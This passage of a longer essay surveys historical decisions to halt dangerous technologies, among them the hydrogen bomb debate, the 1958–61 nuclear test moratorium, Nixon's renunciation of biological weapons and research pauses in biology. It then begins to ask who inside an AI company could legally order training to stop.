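Compton did describe a condition, unrelated to Germany, on which he would have stopped the project. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough heat, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that he and Oppenheimer agreed that the bombs must never be made unless calculations firmly ruled this out.

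The novelist Pearl Buck gave a more precise version in a 1959 magazine article. By her account, Compton told her in an interview that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting the generations that would never be born.

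The three-in-a-million figure was probably never a rule. It comes from an interview fourteen years after the first test, and no known wartime order contains it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected the story in 1976 and insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable. The physics supports him, since air either can sustain such a reaction or it can't. A figure like this could only be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which is very hard to calculate.

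Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot gas would lose by radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Even on assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the losses were always larger, although only by a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond the reach of the bombs then under consideration. They still thought further work was highly desirable.

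That report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test. The physicists were confident in their earlier calculations. But if Compton's limit was real, the people who applied it were also building the bomb, and nobody outside the project could check their answer or even knew there was a question.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

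On 23 September 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Less than two weeks later, Lewis Strauss urged an intensive effort to "get ahead with the Super," the hydrogen bomb. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. At his request, the proposal went to the commission's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Bundy wrote that the commissioners had formal authority but had almost always followed the committee's advice on scientific and technical matters.

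The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, with eight of its nine members present and Glenn Seaborg away in Europe. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and the same report recommended studying how to produce more fissionable material and intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

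Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, signed a statement that the United States should never build a Super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and argued that if the Soviet Union built and used the weapon, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs.

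Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately. They called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and the instruments that had just detected the Soviet atomic bomb would probably detect a test.

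The commissioners then split three to two. Their memorandum to the president, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), shows that they were not simply divided between stopping and racing. David Lilienthal chaired the commission, and Gordon Dean sided with Strauss on this question.

| Who | Advice in autumn 1949 |
|---|---|
| Six members of the advisory committee | Never build it, whatever the Soviet Union does |
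| Fermi and Rabi | Renounce it if the Soviet Union will do the same |
| Lilienthal and Sumner Pike | Do not build it at this time, and say so publicly |
| Henry Smyth | The same, but seek new talks and review the decision early if they fail |
| Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow in secret, then build it if that fails and the military agrees |

All five commissioners accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop a hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the United States. They also accepted that the weapon might add little to American power to retaliate by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs. It could even leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union, since a ship could deliver an explosive too large for any aircraft.

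Dean objected mainly that renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He argued that this would alarm western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Smyth answered part of this worry by pointing out that a decision not to build the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. But reversing it would still lose time, and the commissioners agreed that keeping pace with a determined Soviet effort would require immediate, vigorous action.

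### From five commissioners to one president

The commission normally decided which new weapons to develop, but this time its members thought the consequences so great that only the president should decide. They also had little time, because they expected Congress to act. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was planning a special meeting within weeks, and members of a subcommittee had returned from the laboratories eager for an immediate programme.

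Lilienthal and his two allies gave up the one forum in which they had a majority when they took the matter to Truman. They probably could not have used that majority to stop the bomb, because Strauss had friends in the White House and McMahon could raise the matter in Congress. They had authority over weapons, but it depended on the president's support.

Truman received the divided advice on 9 November. Ten days later he appointed a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Its first meeting was so heated that Acheson stopped holding meetings and went back and forth between the other two. Meanwhile, as Bundy described, the bomb's supporters bypassed the committee. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote a paper that Johnson took directly to the president. They argued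 that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon and that American restraint would not prevent others from building it, but they did not ask for a crash programme.

By 19 January 1950, Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense." Acheson had already talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, and could not see why they thought the Soviet Union might follow an American example of restraint. Bundy, who later became a friend of Oppenheimer's, agreed that neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

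The three men brought Truman a two-page recommendation on 31 January. Lilienthal had accepted it, but when he began to explain his regrets, Truman cut him short. According to an account by Acheson's assistant, who was probably repeating what Acheson told him, the president asked whether the Russians could do it. When everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

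### What did Truman decide?

Truman said very little in public. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he announced that, on his orders, the Atomic Energy Commission would carry on developing every type of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them. His letter to Lilienthal, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), directed the commission to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible. The commission and the Defense Department were to decide the scale and pace of the work jointly.

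The classic analysis of this order is "The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide Without Actually Choosing" (1961), by the political scientist Warner Schilling. Schilling argued that Truman took the smallest step that could settle the quarrel among his advisers and left the larger choices for later. An order to study feasibility did not commit him to producing the bomb, and it seemed to leave time for diplomacy and for reconsidering how much the country should rely on nuclear weapons.

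Finding out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible meant building one. The General Advisory Committee had warned in October 1949 that only an actual test would show whether a design worked. Acheson recognised at the time that once a test had succeeded, a president would find it extremely hard not to produce the weapon while the Soviet Union worked on its own.

Whoever drafted the recommendation also asked whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions." The passage is quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered the day he accepted the recommendation. According to Bundy, Acheson removed another paragraph that would have expressly reserved the decision on development, because Johnson objected. The strategic review was a concession to Lilienthal, who had hoped that it would come first and block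 any immediate action. Instead it followed the decision and became a famous argument for a much tougher cold war policy.

In early March, only five weeks after choosing the smaller step, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. His letter had also given the Defense Department a share in setting the pace, which gave it a permanent way to ask for more. Foster, the acting defence secretary, cited this part of the letter in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he asked for a review of the effort in light of recent progress.

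Schilling's reading explains how a cautious president could start a programme that was hard to stop, but it explains less about why he wanted to start it. Truman already agreed with the Joint Chiefs, and his question at the last meeting suggests he would have approved a more explicit order too. The narrow wording mattered more to Lilienthal, who could sign it without endorsing the bomb.

### The last attempt, in 1952

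In early 1952, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, tried to have the first full test of a hydrogen bomb postponed. He thought the best time to agree on a ban was before anyone had shown that the weapon worked. Bundy found that Bush kept to the secrecy rules and took his case privately as far as Acheson, who would not try to change a plan that had so much technical success and political support. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When someone suggested, for other reasons, waiting until after the presidential election, Truman refused to let politics affect a matter of national security.

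The United States exploded the device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, three days before the election. The winner, Dwight Eisenhower, had no say in it. The *Official History of the USAEC 1950 60* describes him reading a top secret memorandum in which Dean, by then the commission's chairman, reported that "we have detonated the first full-scale thermonuclear device."

The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953, a little over nine months later. It was a weaker design whose yield could not be increased indefinitely, and the Soviet Union first tested a true Super in November 1955.

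### Was there a chance to stop?

*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, sets out the case that the bomb's advocates made in 1949. They believed the Soviet Union was bound to build a hydrogen bomb eventually, so if the United States gave up the weapon, it would become a second-class power at best and have to surrender at worst. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other.

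The known evidence about the Soviet programme supports the first part of their case. Bundy saw no evidence that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. They knew about the idea from their own work, from occasional American statements and from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way. In 1949 he was a junior scientist with no access to Stalin's thinking, but by the time he wrote his memoirs he was a leading critic of the Soviet government and had no reason to flatter his old opponents in Washington.

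This evidence seriously weakens the hope that the Soviet Union would have followed an American example, but it doesn't show that waiting would have been dangerous. Strauss thought that the United States would have been at the Soviet Union's mercy if it had begun only after the first Soviet test. But York compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until August 1953, they would have had plenty of time to build an equivalent weapon, with a far larger stock of atomic bombs to protect them in the meantime. Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically, because he thought no president could have survived the discovery that he had let the Soviet Union get the weapon first.

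York's conclusion also depends on things nobody knew in 1949. The advisory committee's members were guessing when they doubted a Soviet Super would arrive within a decade, and it took six years. They were right about the stock of atomic bombs, though, which was a good reason to think a few years' delay would be survivable.

Bundy believed that Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that someone should have given him another. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a thermonuclear weapon, which was close to the pledge Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The agreement would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Stalin would never have accepted, and scientists on both sides could have continued their theoretical work. If the Soviet Union had tested anyway, the Americans would have found out and could have resumed work towards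 a test of their own.

Offering a test ban would have been an easy way to find out whether the race was a trust dilemma, in which Stalin was willing to hold back if the United States did. Truman's question, whether the Russians could build the bomb, did not address this. Their ability to build it would settle the matter only if they were certain to do so, and a test ban was meant to make holding back worthwhile for them.

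A weakness of the proposed test ban was that a country could have completed a design in secret and then broken the ban with a single test. The advisory committee had expected that a workable weapon might need many tests, which would have given the other side time to respond. The Mike device worked the first time. But it was a huge refrigerated apparatus that no aircraft could have carried, so a country that cheated successfully would still have needed more work to build a weapon it could deliver by air.

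Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, and Sakharov's account suggests that he would not have. The case that the United States missed a chance to prevent the hydrogen bomb is therefore fairly weak, though there is a much stronger case that it could have asked for an agreement at little risk. Neither side ever raised the question with the other, and no record shows that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further. Both governments already had the hydrogen bomb when they suspended testing from 1958 to 1961.

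### Advice without authority

The advisory committee had more influence than most outside experts get. Its report reached the president, won over three of the five commissioners and turned Strauss's proposal into a question for the highest level of government, but the committee could not control the decision made there. Its members obeyed an instruction to keep their recommendations secret, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs were under the same secrecy rules but could speak to the president or his staff without breaking them.

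Secrecy also weakened advisers inside the government. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, worked on the hydrogen bomb question without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States already had, so he could hardly judge the argument that the existing stockpile was enough. Bundy wrote that Kennan never asked for the number. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate could force his choice, and press reports in January led him to hurry.

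Scientists might have slowed the work considerably by collectively refusing to do it, a power that no official had given them. Lilienthal and the other commissioners told Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and that they doubted the government could get it unless leading scientists backed the policy. No such refusal happened, and enough physicists were willing to build the bomb that the government did not need the others.

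Advisers who urged a stop could suffer for it. In 1954, the commission held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, and one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, dismissed that charge as irrelevant. But he also wrote that anyone advising on such matters should be convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities." Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Bundy remarked that President Eisenhower would also have failed Gray's test.

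## When have governments or scientists stopped, and did it last?

People with the power to order a halt have sometimes done so. Dwight Eisenhower suspended American nuclear tests in 1958, and Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. In 1974, biologists put off some of their own genetic engineering experiments. In 2014, the US government stopped paying for certain research on dangerous viruses.

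### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1958, and fallout from their tests worried people worldwide. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and concluded that an agreement to end testing could be effectively supervised. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued on 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) offered to negotiate one. The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of the talks unless the Soviet Union resumed. Once there was an agreement, the United States would extend the halt one year at a time if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

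Unlike the scientists who had advised against the hydrogen bomb, Eisenhower could stop American nuclear tests himself. But he didn't see a halt as disarmament, and expected it to matter only if it led to larger agreements.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958 with a series of tests unfinished, and Britain stopped too. The Soviet Union tested twice more in November. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing. Applying that condition strictly would have ended the moratorium after a week, but he continued the suspension "for the time being," and the Soviet Union then stopped as well.

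Eisenhower later extended the US moratorium on nuclear testing to the end of 1959 to give the negotiators more time. The Soviet Union responded by promising not to test until another country did. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* pointed out that the United States would therefore suffer the propaganda loss if it tested first. The article reported that some Americans were willing to accept that, including Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, who wanted to resume testing underground because he thought the country must not fall behind.

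The nuclear test-ban talks were stuck on how to detect underground explosions. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter explained in December 1959 that the Geneva experts had to rely largely on evidence from a single underground shot to judge their monitoring system. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) complained that Soviet experts would not seriously discuss the limits of seismic detection. He let the American pledge not to test expire two days later, promising only to announce any new tests in advance.

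The two countries had never made a firm mutual commitment, and now the American pledge had lapsed. But neither government wanted to be blamed for ending the halt, and it continued for another twenty months, after fourteen under the pledge.

### What counted as a test?

Eisenhower had also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue, so it was open to argument whether some experiments counted as tests. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how he secretly settled one such argument.

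In June 1959, designers at Los Alamos found that some American nuclear weapons might not be safe in an accident. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosives that squeeze its uranium or plutonium. If a crash or fire set off these explosives at a single point, the weapon was not supposed to produce a nuclear explosion. New calculations cast doubt on this for four types of weapon that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and severely restricted how troops could handle the weapons. Normally the laboratory would have checked the designs with nuclear tests, but the moratorium ruled those out.

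As a substitute, Los Alamos proposed setting off the explosives around far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion, then repeating the experiment with slightly more each time until its staff detected the beginnings of a chain reaction. The laboratory's director insisted that President Eisenhower understand exactly what he was approving. Eisenhower agreed on the understanding that each experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test." Los Alamos carried out 35 of them, and the largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

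The public knew nothing about the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser published his memoirs in 1976. They were a reasonable response to a real danger and could contribute almost nothing to new weapon designs. The US government was keeping its promise, but it had decided in private what that promise meant, and the Soviet Union would have had no way to tell these blasts from a small secret test.

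Thorn and Westervelt concluded that a country which relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a testing halt. They wrote for a weapons laboratory with an obvious interest in testing, but some of their evidence is hard to dismiss. One unsafe weapon could be fixed only because the laboratory happened to have tested a safer version before the halt. Within a year of the halt, much of the laboratory's testing expertise had moved to other work.

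### How the moratorium ended

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. The White House (1961) accused it of hypocrisy and of abandoning the negotiations so that it would be free to test.

American intelligence analysts gave a fuller explanation a week later, in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). The longer the halt lasted, the more the Soviet military wanted to test, probably above all to develop defences against missiles. Soviet leaders had apparently expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. When the Americans hadn't done so by midsummer, Soviet leaders had to decide whether to go first, during a crisis over Berlin in which they wanted to look strong. The analysts thought Soviet leaders made the decision in late July. The Soviets had already spent many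 months preparing the test site in case it was needed.

The analysts were guessing at motives from outside, and they still could not say whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the moratorium. But preparations on that scale show that Soviet leaders had kept the option of restarting quickly. The United States had been slower to prepare. On 5 September, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first American test followed ten days later. It was a small underground explosion, while three of the Soviet tests announced by then had been in the megaton range. The Nevada National Security Site's *NTS 50th Anniversary Newsletter* puts the whole Soviet series at 50 detonations. Kennedy did not approve a large series in the atmosphere until March 1962.

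People who warn against stopping usually have this risk in mind, that the other side will use the time to get ready. The immediate military harm was probably small, since the analysts thought development tests were very unlikely to give the Soviet Union new working weapons within a few months. The political harm was greater, and the Geneva talks collapsed in January 1962.

Test ban talks revived after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left out underground tests, which avoided the detection problem that had blocked a full ban. The two superpowers kept to it, though the National Security Archive notes that France and China ignored it and tested in the atmosphere for years.

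The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Governments had achieved a lasting halt by choosing one that let them keep developing weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, the United States carried out 713 tests in Nevada between August 1963 and September 1992, about one every fifteen days. Eisenhower's science adviser George Kistiakowsky and the weapons physicist Herbert York later observed that the treaty had made unrestrained weapons development "politically respectable."

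### Nixon gives up biological weapons

When Nixon took office in 1969, the United States had spent twenty-five years learning to use diseases as weapons. An army nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before, and members of Congress were asking what else the army was doing. In May 1969, the State Department's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* ordered several departments and agencies to review American policy on chemical and biological weapons, the alternatives to that policy, and the threat from other countries.

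Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan reconstructed the review in a 2009 case study for the National Defense University. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological weapons capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was willing to give it up. Many of the scientists and officials involved thought that germs were slow and unpredictable weapons, of little use to a country that could retaliate with nuclear ones. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Nixon, facing criticism over the Vietnam War, also stood to gain from a popular peaceful gesture.

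President Nixon announced his decision on 25 November 1969. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (State Department, 1969), issued the same day, renounced all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating. It limited research to defensive purposes and required Defense Secretary Melvin Laird to recommend how to dispose of existing weapons. A committee of senior officials would review the programme every year, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would continue to monitor what other countries did.

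In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Eisenhower had offered to stop nuclear testing if the Soviet Union did too. Nixon ordered the United States to give up biological weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union or any other country did. In terms of the race models, Nixon seems to have thought that winning this race was worth very little and that the United States would be safer if no country took part.

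The order had two weak points at home. It allowed research into the offensive uses of germs where this was necessary for defence, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much is necessary. It also depended on officials to obey it. In 1975, a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA, which was responsible for monitoring foreign programmes, had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's instructions. That was enough to kill thousands of people.

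### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

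The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s, it set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, Biopreparat, partly to apply the new methods of genetic engineering to weapons. By most estimates, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof of the programme's scale until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme, and ordered it to stop.

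Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. He may have been excusing his own part in the Soviet programme. But the assumption was natural for people in a secret programme, and the United States had offered no inspections that might have changed their minds.

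The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned that the Soviet Union had cheated on a vast scale, because its reasons for stopping had never depended on Soviet good behaviour. This is encouraging evidence that one country can stop on its own, but it gives less reason to hope that others will follow its example.

### Scientists put off their own experiments

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. As more laboratories learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks.

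The committee's letter appeared in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. Several of its eleven signers had helped invent the methods. They asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The academy could only advise, so nobody had the authority to enforce the request. Berg later wrote that the pause dismayed many scientists but that everyone observed it.

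The request was easier to follow because only a few laboratories could do the work, and the people asking were giving up experiments they wanted to do themselves. They had also promised a conference to decide what came next. About 140 people attended it at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and that the most dangerous ones should wait.

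On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The rules did not bind private companies, though many said they would follow them. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years, as scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

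Competition put the guidelines under strain almost immediately. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to beat other groups to the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The case suggests that the earlier pause may have held partly because it ended before anyone had much to gain from breaking it.

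### A pause in funding for virus research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Some virologists use it to learn which changes might make an animal virus spread between people, so they can watch for those changes in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

In 2014, a series of accidents at American government laboratories came to light, including a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax. On 17 October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding, from any source, to pause voluntarily while advisers studied the risks and benefits.

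The pause initially affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let about half of them continue. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of funding for the riskiest proposals. Laboratories abroad that didn't depend on American money could continue throughout.

Enforcing the funding pause was fairly simple because the government knew what it was paying for and could withhold the money. Deciding which experiments the pause covered was harder. In 2016, NIH officials concluded that it did not cover experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the agency funded through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. Critics have disputed that decision since the Covid-19 pandemic. The wider argument continued after the pause ended in 2017, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another stop to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

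### The four halts compared

| | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Eisenhower, followed by the Soviet Union | Nixon, after a review | Eleven scientists | The White House |
| Mandate | National security; to help talks on a test ban | National security | To advise on hazards, with no power to give orders | Safety of research that the public pays for |
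| What stopped | Nuclear explosions, but not weapons research | All but defensive research | Two kinds of experiment | New federal money for work on three kinds of virus |
| Did rivals stop? | Yes, after two more Soviet tests; France began testing in 1960 | The Soviet Union promised to, then cheated | Yes, by Berg's account | Foreign laboratories did not have to |
| Who checked | Each side, with its own instruments | American officials at home; no inspectors abroad | Other scientists | The funding agency |
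| How long | 34 months | Since 1969 | 7 months | 38 months |
| Why it ended or held | Soviet military pressure and the Berlin crisis | The United States had nuclear weapons and saw little use for germs | Safety rules replaced it | Case-by-case review replaced it |

The two research pauses ended much as their organisers intended. In each case, someone was responsible for working out safer conditions, and the research resumed once they had. The test moratorium was also meant to lead to something better, but its success depended on a treaty with a rival.

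Only Nixon's halt was meant to be permanent, and it has lasted longest. But Nixon was also giving up much less than the two superpowers were under the test moratorium, when they were supposed to stop improving the weapons they relied on most. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a firm decision by one leader works better than a conditional deal.

### Were these technologies easy to give up?

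The order that ended the biological weapons programme also covered chemical weapons. Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first and extended this promise to incapacitating ones, but he kept a stockpile to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He also exempted herbicides and riot control agents, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon gave up only the weapons that his advisers thought they could do without.

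That is good evidence that low military value made the halt easier, though it doesn't prove that biological weapons were worthless. Issues in Science and Technology describes Nixon as ending the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition", and Soviet leaders evidently thought such weapons were worth an enormous secret effort. The halt depended on their value to a country that already had nuclear weapons. A government that believed a new weapon would give it a decisive strategic advantage could not reason the same way, because it would have nothing comparable to fall back on if a rival built it first. Even a large stock of atomic bombs had not persuaded Truman that he could do without the hydrogen bomb.

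Neither scientific pause put anyone's survival or a large industry at risk. A seven-month delay could make a biologist miss out on a discovery or a prize, but no country would lose a war because of it. So none of the four cases is an example of a government giving up something it believed would decide its future.

### The trouble with choosing cases that stopped

The four cases also have a more basic flaw as evidence, because they were chosen from instances in which somebody stopped. They can help explain something about how a halt happens, but not how likely one is. To estimate how often governments stop, a researcher would have to list dangerous and valuable technologies without knowing what happened to them, then count how many were halted. The list would include the hydrogen bomb and many other weapons that nobody in power tried to prevent.

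Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, offered a wider survey in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* to answer the claim that nobody ever holds back from a valuable technology. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and some medical research, such as vaccine trials that American regulators had blocked for decades. She thought the genetic modification of people was notable because many countries had barely pursued it, despite its possible economic value and without any explicit agreement among them. A Chinese court imprisoned a Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos that became living children.

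Her list refutes the claim that stopping is impossible. Regulators and public opinion have held back technologies worth a great deal of money, often without a treaty or a dramatic decision. But Grace compiled the list by looking for restraint, so, like the four cases, it cannot show how common restraint is. She also raised one of the main objections herself, that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons might just not be very useful.

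Many of her other examples offered little advantage to a country that moved first. Even if genetic modification could make people more capable, a government would wait twenty years or more for the children to grow up, giving rivals plenty of time to respond. Geoengineering would affect the climate for everyone, so one country could hardly use it to get ahead of others. Restraint in nuclear power was also far from universal. France built reactors quickly while other countries held back, and nobody feared that this would let France dominate them.

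There is also a bias in the other direction. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people probably underestimate how often societies hold back, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. A weapon that a ministry quietly rejected in its first year has no test site or famous inventor, and may have no historian. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so nobody can say whether a complete list would make restraint look more or less common.

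### Who was paying?

Governments paid for nearly all the work in these four cases. Nixon could close a weapons programme because the army ran it, and the White House could pause virus research by withholding grants. Neither needed a new law or had to override a company's property rights. The NIH had the most influence over recombinant DNA research when universities did nearly all of it, and its guidelines became largely voluntary wherever private funding replaced government funding.

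Berg drew this lesson himself in a 2008 Nature article. He urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, and warned that it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI. Their employers pay for training runs with money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop them by refusing a grant.

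## Who inside an AI company can order a stop?

A company that pays for its own training runs can also cancel them. In an American corporation, the board of directors has that authority because it oversees the business and hires and fires the chief executive. Boards leave most such decisions to the chief executive, but their authority matters when the chief executive wants to continue and somebody else thinks the work has become too dangerous. Whether the directors would then order a stop depends on who elects them and whose interests the law requires them to serve, and whether the order would hold depends largely on the staff.

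### Could shareholders sue over a stop?

Directors of an ordinary company must act with reasonable care and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. They don't have to pursue every profit. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, judges apply the business judgment rule, presuming that a decision was legitimate if the directors informed themselves, acted honestly and had no conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly.

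Courts can be very deferential to the people who run a company. In the 1960s, the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team without lights for night games. A shareholder sued, claiming that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights, and that Wrigley refused because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court ruled against the shareholder in 1968 because he had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

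A Delaware judge was less tolerant in 2010, when he struck down a plan that restricted what eBay, a minority shareholder in Craigslist, could do with its shares. The people who ran Craigslist had adopted the plan to protect the company's character as a community service from eBay. The judge reasoned that directors of a for-profit company cannot pursue a social goal unless doing so is meant to benefit shareholders eventually.

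An AI company's board could probably defend a pause under these rules by arguing that a disaster would hurt shareholders through lawsuits, harsh new laws and lost customers. Directors who ignore a danger also face some legal risk. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, Delaware's supreme court ruled in 2019 that a shareholder could sue the company's directors for allegedly having no system to oversee food safety.

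A permanent halt would be harder to defend. If the directors said they were giving up the company's main business for the good of humanity, at the shareholders' expense, their argument would be close to the one that lost in the Craigslist case. They would do better to argue that the shareholders would also die if the company continued. No court appears to have ruled on a decision to stop AI training, so nobody knows how a judge would respond to that argument.

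### Founders who choose the directors

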